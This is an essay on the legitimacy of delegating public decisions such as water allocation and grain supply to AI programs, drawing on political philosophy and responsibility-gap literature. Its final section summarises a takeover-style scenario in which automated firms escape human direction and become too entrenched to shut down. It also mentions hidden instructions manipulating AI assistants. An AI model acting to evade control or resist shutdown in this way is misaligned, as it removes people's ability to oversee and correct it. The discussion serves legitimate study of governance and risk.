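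Setting the objective is therefore a necessary part of democratic delegation, but it rarely settles everything that matters. This weakens the claim that an intelligible principle is sufficient more than it weakens the case for delegation. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) treats the principle as one safeguard among several. American courts expect Congress to be especially explicit when it delegates "major questions". Agencies must notify the public of proposed rules, consider comments and give their true reasons rather than justifications invented afterwards. Courts can check whether an agency weighed the evidence even when they cannot judge the technical result. Caputo's subject is the governance of AI, where he would let a system propose a safety threshold but might leave final acceptance to an accountable person.

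The district could adopt similar safeguards. The board could publish how the objective would allocate water in a wet, a normal and a dry year, hear the rice growers, and vote on the three plans instead of the formula alone. It could also instruct the program to stop and return the decision to the board whenever the cost of the village's guarantee passed $60. These safeguards would make the plan slower to change, which is a drawback during a drought, but the board would have decided what happens when the guarantee is expensive as well as when it is cheap.

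An agency that reads an existing statute, such as an old water law, as permission to automate now has less reason to expect a court to agree. Coglianese and Lehr wrote when courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, and they warned that this could change. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024 because, according to Caputo, it thought deference gave agencies too much autonomy with too little oversight.

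In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that a liberal democracy should not want its officials to carry out instructions perfectly, an objection that better drafting could not meet. Civil servants who object, judges who block orders and administrators who demand a justification all slow the use of power, including power that voters have granted, while a program does none of this. Livermore calls a state that has removed these points of resistance an "algoarchy", and he doubts that isolated workers clicking "approve" would restore them.

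The discretion that lets a gatekeeper refuse to cut off the village also lets him act corruptly, for example by opening the gate for his cousin. Livermore accepts this, and thinks Albania may have a defensible case for its plan to let an AI system choose the winners of all government supply contracts, worth over a billion dollars a year. He adds that contracts can also bring new communities into politics, and that a system built to stop favouritism may not distinguish this from favouritism. His argument gives a democracy a reason to keep staff who can refuse an order, but it doesn't establish how much favouritism the district should tolerate in return.

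### Better results as a title to decide

A supporter of automation could set aside the question of who gave the orders and argue from results. If a program wastes less water and leaves fewer households short than the manager did, refusing to use it deprives people of water they need. Coglianese and Lai point out in *Assessing Automated Administration* that human administration has well-documented errors and biases, and they advise officials to ask whether an AI tool is likely to outperform it, a test that an imperfect program may pass.

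Danaher shows how a stronger political conclusion could follow from David Estlund's account of "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If a procedure's legitimacy depends on reaching good outcomes, and some people are better at finding them, then it seems legitimate to give those people authority. The same reasoning supports giving authority to a program that finds good outcomes better than any person does. Estlund set out the argument for epistocracy in order to resist it. Knowing the right answer does not by itself entitle anyone to command, just as a doctor who is right about a patient's diet is not entitled to lock the patient's kitchen.

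The philosopher Joseph Raz's version avoids this leap. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises his view as holding that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. The villagers want a reliable supply. If the program's schedule provides that more often than fighting over the gates does, they have a reason to accept it, and they do not need to understand the calculation. But they must be able to judge its record for themselves. Rost doubts that people could do so if a system's abilities far exceeded theirs. An irrigation schedule is much easier to judge, because anyone can tell whether the water arrives.

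Judging an allocation by its results also requires a measure of good results, and the plan that leaves the village dry scores better on total value. The argument from results is therefore strongest where the rival measures agree. For example, a program that finds leaks can give everyone more water, and it would be hard to defend leaving it switched off. Where one user's gain is another's loss, anyone who says the program "allocates better" has already assumed an answer to the dispute.

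### Reasons people could accept

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that officials should justify their use of power by "public reason", in terms those citizens can share. Reuben Binns applied this idea to software in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018). He argues that decision-makers who use an algorithm owe a justification to the people it affects. Because algorithms embody contestable assumptions about facts and values, the justification must appeal to principles that reasonable people with different outlooks could accept, not just ones that convince the designer. The test is what those people could fairly be asked to accept, which may differ from what they would say in a survey.

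Administrative law has accepted a less demanding standard of justification. In The Regulatory Review's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr argue that officials need not show why a measure reduces a harm, only that it optimises a well-constructed objective relevant to policy. But Bell, a law professor at Rutgers, argues that AI strains the principles that officials judge people individually by announced criteria, that rules connect means to ends, and that outsiders can review decisions.

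The district's linear program shows that an explanation can be complete and still fail Binns's test. A villager who asked why she got no water could check the arithmetic on paper, and no official could give a more exact account. But she could reasonably reject the principle that a household's claim to drinking water depends on what it can pay. The floor of 30 units does better on the test because a rice grower could accept that drinking water should come before crops for sale, even though she loses her whole harvest.

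Public reason is harder to apply to finer questions. Reasonable people may agree on a minimum supply and still disagree about whether the next unit of water should go to fruit, rice or fish, and each can defend an answer in terms the others understand. If legitimacy required everyone to accept the weights given to each use, the district could never legitimately release water. A defender of Binns can reply that people need to accept only the procedure for choosing among reasonable weights, such as a public vote with a right of appeal. Public reason would then rule out some objectives and leave the choice among the rest to politics.

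Machine learning makes the first step harder because a model may not yield reasons that anyone can state. Caputo thinks that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, and monitoring of a model's written reasoning could eventually let courts learn more about a program's motives than about a human agency's. Until then, a fluent explanation from a language model resembles the after-the-fact justifications that courts already refuse to accept from agencies.

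### Better outcomes with less participation

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in decisions. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less able to do either. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, even if every outcome improves.

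Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse, where a program stores each item on whatever shelf has space. This wastes less room than sorting by type, and everyone understands its purpose, but no worker can find anything without the program's directions. Danaher fears that public decisions could come to depend on programs in the same way as agencies add one useful system after another, each built on the last. He thinks citizens need more than a general statement of what a system is for, though they do not need to follow every step.

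Danaher sees benefits in these systems, such as smart electricity grids that help to use renewable power and programs that detect tax evasion. He does not recommend removing them. He examines ways to keep the benefits while restoring participation, and finds each one inadequate. Human review fails if the reviewer cannot understand the program, and if only specialists can, power passes to them. Drugs or implants that modestly improved people's thinking would not let them follow a calculation over billions of records. Letting citizens record what officials do would give them more data, but they still would not know how the program used it.

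A personal AI assistant seems more promising, and technology has moved towards it since Danaher wrote. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines "digital twins", models that represent one citizen's political preferences and could help her assess far more proposals than she has time to read. It treats accurate representation as a precondition and studies how hidden instructions in a text could manipulate the debate. Danaher worried instead about partnerships like the human-computer chess teams of his day, in which strong players often did worse because they second-guessed the machine. A villager whose twin comments on every water plan may formally take part more often while thinking less about water. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) also accepts language models for tasks such as translation, but expects a loss of legitimacy whenever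 high-stakes deliberation depends on deep learning.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, disputes his first premise. It argues that opacity is not wrong in itself but makes rule illegitimate when it leads officials to violate duties they owe the public. An algorithm does not seem to have such duties. Even if that is true, the board that installed the algorithm does, and opacity can stop the board from fulfilling them.

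Whether the second premise holds depends on how the schedule was set before the program. If the district's manager used to draw it up alone, the villagers had no part in it to lose, and a published objective might give them their first chance to object. Danaher answers a similar point by saying that present deference to experts is a compromise worth overcoming. That is a fair ideal, but it is as much an objection to the manager as to the program. His argument is strongest where people currently make the decisions together, as when farmers on a canal meet each week to settle their turns. If software replaced those meetings, the farmers would lose their say in the schedule even if the software never misjudged a turn.

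### Kindness without a check

In republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, the danger is the power to interfere arbitrarily. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone has that power over them, even if that person never uses it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. Suppose a company runs the district's gates and has sent the village 30 units of water every year for a decade, but could change the amount tomorrow without asking anybody. In Pettit's terms, the company dominates the villagers because they depend on its goodwill to keep their water.

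This gives a precise reason to care about overrides. Even if the program includes the 30 units as a constraint, the company still dominates the villagers if it can delete that constraint. A law against deleting it does more, provided the villagers can find out about a breach and have somewhere to challenge it. Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* argues that members of a political community must be able to determine whether those with power over them use it legitimately and with proper authority. People who govern through computational systems therefore owe the community an explanation of those systems, even if no individual has suffered a bad decision.

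Critics of Pettit object that his standard rules out too much, since almost any institution strong enough to protect the village could also harm it. Pettit replies that a state's coercion does not dominate citizens who share control over it equally. No real state fully meets this condition, so the standard is more useful for comparing arrangements than for passing or failing them. An elected board that must publish and defend any change to the floor dominates the villagers less than a company that doesn't have to, even if the company has been more generous.

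Rost asks when such control would stop working. He argues that theories of legitimate government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar mental abilities, and he tests the idea on a hypothetical superintelligent authority with a limited mandate. He finds structural failures on four of his six criteria. Better institutions might limit the authority's scope and help society withstand its breakdown. Rost sees no institutional remedy for reasoning that citizens cannot comprehend or for a permanent gap in capability, and he thinks these problems call for new political theory. He also finds that safeguards that normally back each other up begin to fail together, because each relies on people's ability to oversee the system.

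No existing water program comes close to Rost's case, but one of his requirements applies to ordinary software. A body that may override a system must have the abilities needed to do so. After ten years of automatic scheduling, the board might still have the legal right to switch the program off but no one who could run the canal by hand. Pulling Coglianese and Lehr's plug would then leave the district without a plan. A board that wants to be able to override the program has to pay people to practise doing so.

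### Firms to which nobody delegated

These arguments apply more easily to a public body that delegates than to a firm. When an elected board hires a contractor to run its program, the contractor has a mandate to interpret, and the board can withdraw it. When 200 farms sign up to a platform, each consents to a contract, but no legislature has asked the operator to decide how the valley uses its water, and the village downstream has not consented to anything. Coglianese and Lehr's defence does not cover this case because it relies on authorised officials to set the objective. A platform that sets its own objective brings back the problem of a private party's self-interest.

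Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that law can keep up with such firms. He describes companies that build their position lawfully, move between jurisdictions more easily than regulators can, and sell to the governments that ought to check them. He also claims that autonomous AI is beginning to fall outside the distinction between legal and illegal altogether, because a program is not a legal person and does not respond to sanctions. The first argument is more persuasive than the second. A pumping schedule may be no one's act in Veitch's sense, but a company issues it, and a court can fine that company.

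In *The New Utilities* (2018), the American legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman revives the idea of the public utility for private firms that control infrastructure. He justifies it by the firm's scale, how much other activity depends on its service, and how vulnerable its users are to exploitation. The remedies include separating the essential service from the firm's other businesses, requiring it to serve everyone on fair terms, and setting up a public alternative. On this view, the platform has duties because it controls something people need, even though nobody delegated anything to it. A district could forbid the operator from using what it learns from the farms' pumps to trade crops, and require it to serve the smallest farm at the same rate as the largest.

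Utility regulation also has drawbacks. A regulator that guarantees a firm's position may protect it from competitors, and a firm with one regulator knows whom to lobby. Elinor Ostrom's work suggests spreading authority out instead. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that had managed shared resources for generations without relying on a central state or private ownership of the whole, including irrigators in Spain and the Philippines. The lasting arrangements had features in common, which included clear boundaries, rules that users could change, easy monitoring, penalties that started small, and smaller organisations nested within larger ones. Where farmers take water in turn, monitoring takes almost no effort, because the next farmer in line is already at the ditch and can see whether her neighbour stops on time.

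Software can undermine this, because a farmer can see an open gate but not whether a model has started to favour large customers. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, applies Ostrom's principles to AI models and the computing power behind them, and finds that the principles that assume monitoring is easy transfer badly to opaque systems. He favours federations of public computing cooperatives but warns that each remedy moves the risk of capture somewhere else. In a cooperative, for example, whoever designs the allocation rules becomes the gatekeeper.

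In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) also want many centres of authority, with checks and balances among people, states, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. They treat these systems as a fourth kind of actor, but stress that this label describes what the systems do and does not make them persons. A platform operator could still use the label to shift blame onto its software.

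### Project Cybersyn

Chile made the best-known attempt to combine computers, public ownership and worker participation. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development corporation, invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help run the companies that Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising. The fullest history is Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

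The project had four parts. A network of telex machines, which sent typed messages over telephone-like lines, connected state enterprises to Santiago. A program called Cyberstride checked their production figures for unusual changes. A simulator was meant to show how the economy might respond to a policy, though it stayed experimental. The fourth part, which became famous, was a futuristic operations room with seven swivel chairs, where officials could call up charts with buttons in the armrests. Chile had few computers, and the project relied on a single mainframe.

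In Cybersyn, people decided who should receive what, and the system had no objective function of the kind that governs the irrigation district. Beer designed it to protect a factory's independence. If Cyberstride detected a problem, it warned the enterprise first, and the warning went to a higher level only if the enterprise had not solved the problem within an agreed time. The power to override the enterprise thus passed upwards by default after a delay, a more careful arrangement than in many later systems.

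In October 1972 truck owners opposed to Allende went on strike, and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. The government used the telex network to learn which roads were open and where goods were running short, and directed the remaining trucks accordingly. Participants later said that about 200 trucks had done the work of some 40,000. Historians agree that the network helped, but it is harder to establish how much. Workers and volunteers also kept factories and deliveries going, and the strike ended in November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. Cybersyn contributed mainly through the telex network. Cyberstride and the unfinished operations room played little part, so the episode is better evidence for fast communication than for computed planning.

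Worker participation is also in dispute. Beer wanted workers to help build the models of their own factories, since they knew the production process. Medina found that engineers mostly dealt with managers and technical staff, and that workers had little influence over the models. Critics at the time feared a government that ran the country by computer, while Beer insisted he had designed the opposite. The equipment could have served either purpose, because factories could use it to report shortages and ministries could use it to demand explanations. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before it was clear which use would prevail.

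### Planning with several goals

Recent proposals for democratic planning try to avoid relying on a single objective. Benanav (2025), in *Beyond Capitalism I*, argues that capitalism forces every social value into one monetary measure, and proposes an economy organised around several goals. Autonomy's *Beyond capitalism*, a later part of the same project, objects that present institutions treat aims such as sustainability and meaningful work as constraints on a search for efficiency. The irrigation district likewise treats the village as a constraint on efficiency.

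Benanav would let firms spend their operating budgets freely but give major investment decisions to elected boards of workers, consumers, experts and members of the wider public. A public "Data Matrix" would forecast the consequences of rival proposals, but he insists in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that it would have no power to decide. He rejects the usual method of asking people for their values, weighting them and applying the result, because people rarely know in advance how they rank their values or what a value such as sustainability requires. They find out by choosing between actual projects and living with the consequences. The board faced the same difficulty when drought meant giving up more to keep its guarantee. Benanav would have people vote on plans instead of giving the machine weights to apply.

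The critic Evgeny Morozov thinks even this leaves too much to official procedure. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, he argues that people's values change as they use a technology, so a board has no stable standpoint from which to direct it. He would fund many local experiments, such as AI models run by cities and cooperatives. Benanav replies that experiments compete for money. If a school district's new AI system would take 20 to 30 million points from an annual education budget of 100 million, somebody has to decide what to give up. In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov complains that Benanav misread him, because Morozov had acknowledged that Benanav does not treat values as fixed.

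Benanav's argument is stronger than Morozov's for water and power. Morozov's experiments suit a language archive, which uses little that other communities need, but two towns cannot both experiment with the same reservoir. Benanav's boards, however, would be too slow for daily operations. Elected representatives can argue for months about where to build a canal, but they cannot vote each time its gates open, so a program will have to make the decisions between meetings.

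In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) suggest narrowing what the program decides by replacing optimisation with "satisficing", or seeking a plan that is good enough on every count instead of the best on one. The district's board could set minimums of 30 units for the village, 30 for the orchard and 20 for rice. The program would meet those every day without asking the board, which would decide what to do with the remaining 20 units at its next meeting.

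## Who is responsible when no person chose the outcome

The irrigation district had one board and one program, so a villager without water knew whom to question. When many organisations share a supply chain, people who go short may not be able to find anyone who caused the shortage. This is the "problem of many hands" that Bovens describes, and it goes back to Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson argued that blaming whoever is at the top, or the whole group, distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether she acted freely and knowingly.

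### Three ordering systems and a late ship

Suppose a flour mill, an animal feed maker and a food wholesaler supply a region with grain. Each uses 300 tonnes of imported grain a week and previously stored 600 tonnes in case a ship came two weeks late. The port terminal holds another 300 tonnes, which its managers sell to whoever orders first.

Each firm installs a program and sets it to cover a two-week delay at the lowest storage cost. In the old records the programs learn from, the terminal always filled emergency orders within a day. Each program therefore cuts its firm's stock to 300 tonnes and relies on the terminal for the second week. Every firm's plan passes a test against the worst delay on record.

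Then a ship comes two weeks late. The region needs 1,800 tonnes over the fortnight, but the firms hold 900 and the terminal 300. At the start of the second week, all three programs order the terminal's entire reserve. The clerk on duty fills the first order in the queue, which happens to be the feed maker's. The pigs are fed that week, but the bakeries have no flour. Every program has worked as specified, and nobody decided that the region should run short.

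The mill could correctly say that the region would have run short even if the mill had kept its 600 tonnes, although the shortage would have been 300 tonnes instead of 600. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson considers a similar excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", and replies that if it clears one person, it clears all the others in turn. He therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would have required it in the absence of other actions sufficient to produce that outcome. Any two of the stock cuts are enough to cause a shortage, so no single cut was necessary. But if the feed maker had kept its full stock, the mill's cut would have made the difference between no shortage and one of 300 tonnes. The mill's cut is therefore a cause, and so are the other two.

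The firms could also plead ignorance. Thompson accepts this plea only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible even if she did not foresee the exact mistake, as long as she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The mill's managers knew that the other firms bought from the same terminal, which weakens their plea. Even so, no one could accuse them of more than a routine saving on storage, which seems a small fault compared with a week without bread. Thompson also recognises that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults.

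Computers make the problem worse, as the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996. She described four barriers to accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) revisits. When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who caused a harm. Calling errors "bugs" makes them seem unavoidable, so nobody asks whether a developer was at fault. Blaming the computer hides the people who could answer for it. Software companies also claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability in the terms of service. The grain programs had no bug, but a spokesman could still blame "the system" for failing to anticipate the delay.

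### Matthias's argument

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines create a further problem, because some of their actions have no responsible person at all. His argument has four steps:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough knowledge and control of its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, in response to surroundings its makers cannot predict.
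3. For some of its actions, then, neither the maker nor the operator has enough knowledge or control.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

The first step reflects how people already divide responsibility for ordinary products. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because he knew how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias says an operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user, because the user learns from it what to expect.

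Matthias imagines a lift that learns to adapt to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall, but it could not have predicted this delay. The lift also learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

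In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but it matters because someone who cannot predict a machine's next action may still know that it will sometimes go wrong.

Learning also explains less of the grain shortage than the argument implies. If an engineer at each firm had written the rule "keep 300 tonnes and order the rest from the terminal", the region would have run just as short. Each firm could have read and understood its own rule, but it could not have seen that the other two had the same one.

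### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, also trace the problem to more than learning. Bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps long before AI, which adds new versions of them and makes it harder for individuals to foresee results. They distinguish four gaps, and the grain shortage can illustrate each:

- **Culpability** is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control. No manager intended the shortage, and each can say that she could not have foreseen it.
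- **Moral accountability** is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. When a baker asks the mill's buyer why the store is half empty, the buyer can say only that the program recommended it.
- **Public accountability** is the duty of public agents to explain their actions to a forum, as in Bovens's definition. If parliament questions the agriculture minister, she may not know how much grain the firms held, because the relevant decisions were made by private firms' software.
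- **Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. Nobody at the firms or the terminal had the job of asking what would happen if all three orders arrived together.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that making AI explainable is not enough to close these gaps and is not always necessary. A full printout of the mill's program would not show the wholesaler's stock. But a manager can be responsible for how she uses an opaque system if she knows its limits and has the training and authority to act on them.

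### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, people often find someone to blame. The terminal's clerk sent the last grain to the pigs, and her name is on the delivery note, but she was following her managers' rule and had no authority to change the order of the queue.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents in which the nearest human operator absorbed the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

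At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that should have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error for the partial meltdown. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, American news reports focused on the pilots. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot had suddenly handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, but whenever one of them began to correct this, the stall warning started again. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts.

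In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who had no way to see the malfunction. Investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. This suggests that the clerk would be less likely to be blamed if the first public account of the shortage came from an inquiry rather than from a baker's complaint.

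Elish chose famous accidents to explain a concept, so they cannot show how often operators take undue blame. The operators were not faultless, either. The pilots made a basic flying error, and the Uber driver, according to reports, may have been watching a video. Still, the cases show that a person's share of the blame can be much larger than her share of the control, so a responsibility gap and a scapegoat can exist together.

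### The sceptics' reply

Several philosophers doubt that there is much of a responsibility gap. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who deploys a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce the risks. She cannot predict what it will do, but she is plainly to blame when it injures somebody. She would also be to blame if she knew the risk was high and ignored it, or if she intended the harm. A gap could therefore arise only if everyone involved had taken proper care, and Königs says that those who believe in gaps have not specified when that happens. On his argument, careless people would still be to blame, so gaps would not reward carelessness in the way some fear.

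On this view, deploying a system one cannot predict is itself a choice that someone can answer for. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci partly agree: they would hold a manager culpable if she allowed a car onto public roads knowing that nobody could predict its behaviour well enough. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines, but this hardly applies to the mill's program, since the mill had managed for years without it by keeping a fuller store.

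Königs adds that it may be just to make people pay for harm even when they are not to blame. Lawyers call this strict liability. Under it, the bakers could recover their losses without proving that any firm had been careless.

Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denying that technology creates a gap. Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which Königs discusses, also narrows the problem by counting a gap only where a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Königs objects that this depends on which human one imagines. A buyer who worked alone from the mill's records might have made the same cut and been no more to blame than the program's owners, but one who had lunch with her counterparts at the other firms might have learned that they were all counting on the same 300 tonnes. The firms lost that chance to learn of each other's plans when they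 automated their orders, though the comparison does not settle who is responsible.

Another disagreement is partly about how to define a responsibility gap. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies to Königs that a gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. Königs had anticipated something like this objection, writing that if a gap is a problem by definition, his claim is simply that such gaps do not exist. Danaher, by contrast, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome. If the last grain could go either to a hospital kitchen or to a school, letting a machine choose might spare a clerk a terrible decision, but the people who went without would still want to know who had chosen the machine's rule.

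Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges. A bridge may collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this if the risk to each person was as low as technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the dispute is about what counts as reasonable care for AI, and that letting engineers set the standard would give experts a decision that belongs to the public.

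### When every firm has taken care

The reply works well for a single firm and a single system. Königs explicitly sets aside the problem of many hands, and his engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle by herself. In the grain case, each firm chose to deploy its program but thought it was taking almost no risk. If only one firm had cut its stock, the region would have lost nothing. The second cut created a shortage of 300 tonnes, and the third raised it to 600. Blaming only the last firm to cut would be arbitrary, since all three did the same thing for the same reason.

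A sceptic could reply that the standard of care should be higher. The mill knew that its rivals used the terminal, so it should have asked how heavily they relied on it. This demand is reasonable, especially after one shortage, when any firm that still counted on the whole reserve would be careless. But the rivals might refuse to answer, and competition law may limit what they can tell each other about their stocks. The next shortage might also have a cause that none of them had considered, such as all three programs hiring the same lorries. The sceptic's argument is therefore stronger for repeated failures than for new ones.

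The firms' software may involve still more companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes "AI supply chains", in which separate companies provide the computing power, data, models and finished product. It lists dispersed responsibility among the ways such chains cause harm. Outputs are also hard to trace to their source, because different inputs can produce the same result. The paper uses a stylised healthcare example, so it shows how responsibility could become dispersed but does not measure how often this happens.

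Real disputes, such as the lawsuits against many separate companies over the 2021 Texas blackout, have a similar structure. Responsibility would be even harder to assign in a "production web", a risk scenario in which automated companies trade mainly with one another.

### What each remedy closes

Strict liability would compensate the bakers and could also change what the firms do. Suppose each missing tonne costs the region $1,000 and a two-week delay happens once in ten years. The shortage then costs an average of $60,000 a year. If storing an extra 300 tonnes costs a firm $12,000 a year, the three firms together save $36,000 a year by cutting their stocks, which is less than they would owe on average under strict liability. Under a fault-based rule, a court might find that all three had taken reasonable care, and they would keep the saving.

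Suppose the law divides the loss equally among the firms that cut their stocks, whether or not they were careless. Each firm then expects to pay $20,000 a year, which is more than it would cost to refill its store, so one of them refills. The other two still face a shortage of 300 tonnes and an expected bill of $15,000 each, so a second firm refills too. The third can safely rely on the terminal. But the rule works only if the firms know about each other's stocks. A mill that thinks it is the only one counting on the terminal expects to pay nothing, so it will cut its stock.

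Even when it works, strict liability doesn't establish who was at fault or oblige anyone to explain the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a rich company may simply pay, and that rules about compensation can draw attention away from prevention. Other remedies are better suited to the four gaps:

| Gap | Most useful remedy | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A named owner of the regional risk, who is to blame if she neglects it | A first shortage that no careful person would have foreseen |
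| Moral accountability | A duty on each firm to explain its stock plan to those who depend on it | The combined effect, which no firm can explain from its own records |
| Public accountability | A duty to explain to a public body that can demand records from every firm | Decisions that the body lacks the skill to examine |
| Active responsibility | A named owner with the power to stop or change a plan | Risks outside her knowledge or authority |

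The named owner comes closest to Thompson's own solution, which is to appoint overseers who monitor how an organisation works and make or recommend changes. People then know whom to blame if the overseers fail to act. Overseers need to be both independent and knowledgeable, and these requirements can conflict. The person who best understands the terminal probably works there, while an outsider may not know that all three firms buy from it. Overseeing several firms also requires an authority that can bind all of them.

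It is less clear whether a person can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring it, which is the question *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines. A director who promised in advance to answer for the grain supply would at least give the bakers someone to question. But Thompson notes that officials sometimes "take responsibility" without facing consequences. The opposite danger is that the firms might name a junior manager who could not see their stocks or change their orders, which would create Elish's crumple zone before anything goes wrong.

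The owner therefore needs the power to stop the three programs early, because switching them off once the ship is late does not produce any grain. A month before the delay, she could have prevented the shortage by ordering two of the firms to refill their stores. During the delay, she could still have suspended the queue and sent the terminal's 300 tonnes to the mill. That would have covered only part of the shortage, but the bakeries would have had flour.

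A single orchestration platform for all three firms could also do this job. Its operator would see that the programs depended on the same reserve, and after a shortage the bakers would know which company to sue. But the operator would then decide how much grain each firm held and, in a shortage, which customers went without. A public overseer that could see the firms' stock figures and intervene only in emergencies would leave daily orders to the firms, though it would act more slowly.

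## Risk scenarios and expert judgement: production that escapes human direction

The grain firms could still switch off their programs, and they needed people to buy their flour, feed and groceries. Some AI researchers worry about an economy in which firms could do without human managers and eventually without human customers. No such economy exists, so the evidence consists of stories, arguments about incentives, and experts' estimates.

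### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described such an economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, humanity dies out although no single person, company or machine causes it:

1. Software companies sell competing "management assistants", which read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them.
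2. Firms that automate less fall behind, so the software spreads to nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.
3. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with one another, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. Banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies. Auditors lose the payment records they relied on, and even board members cannot tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing" humanity.
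5. People enjoy cheap goods and come to depend on them. Competition law looks for harm to consumers, so lawyers struggle to build a case.
6. People finally agree that the firms' goals threaten human survival, but by then the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, gradually run out.

Critch loosely describes each firm's aim in the story as maximising production, but nobody writes down the true objective, which does the damage. It lies in a large, opaque set of parameters that engineers tuned on business practices that worked in the early years.

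Critch also varies how the story begins. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In the fastest version, programs that negotiate and carry out deals without managers reach almost every major company within 150 days. They build free solar-powered houses and robot farms that feed much of humanity at no charge, so few people want to oppose them. On Pettit's account of domination, there would be a danger even while the food is still arriving, because people would depend on a supplier they could not control.

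### Why stopping one firm would not be enough

Critch calls the common pattern in these stories a "robust agent-agnostic process". His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up.

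In the production web, competition keeps the process going. Suppose a regulator orders one mill to have a person approve every grain purchase, which takes a day. A rival mill whose program buys in seconds gets the cheapest cargoes and then takes the first mill's customers. The region soon has as much unsupervised buying as before.

A rule that applied to every mill would remove the rival's advantage. Critch similarly says of the walkers that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave. He recommends designing AI systems that strongly prefer not to harm people and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he doesn't specify that level. Some of these processes are useful, such as the safety routines of a well-run organisation, which can keep working whoever is on shift.

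### Sorting harms by who created them

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies society-wide harms from AI by asking a series of questions about the technology's creators. A case moves to the next question each time the answer is yes.

| Question | Category if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
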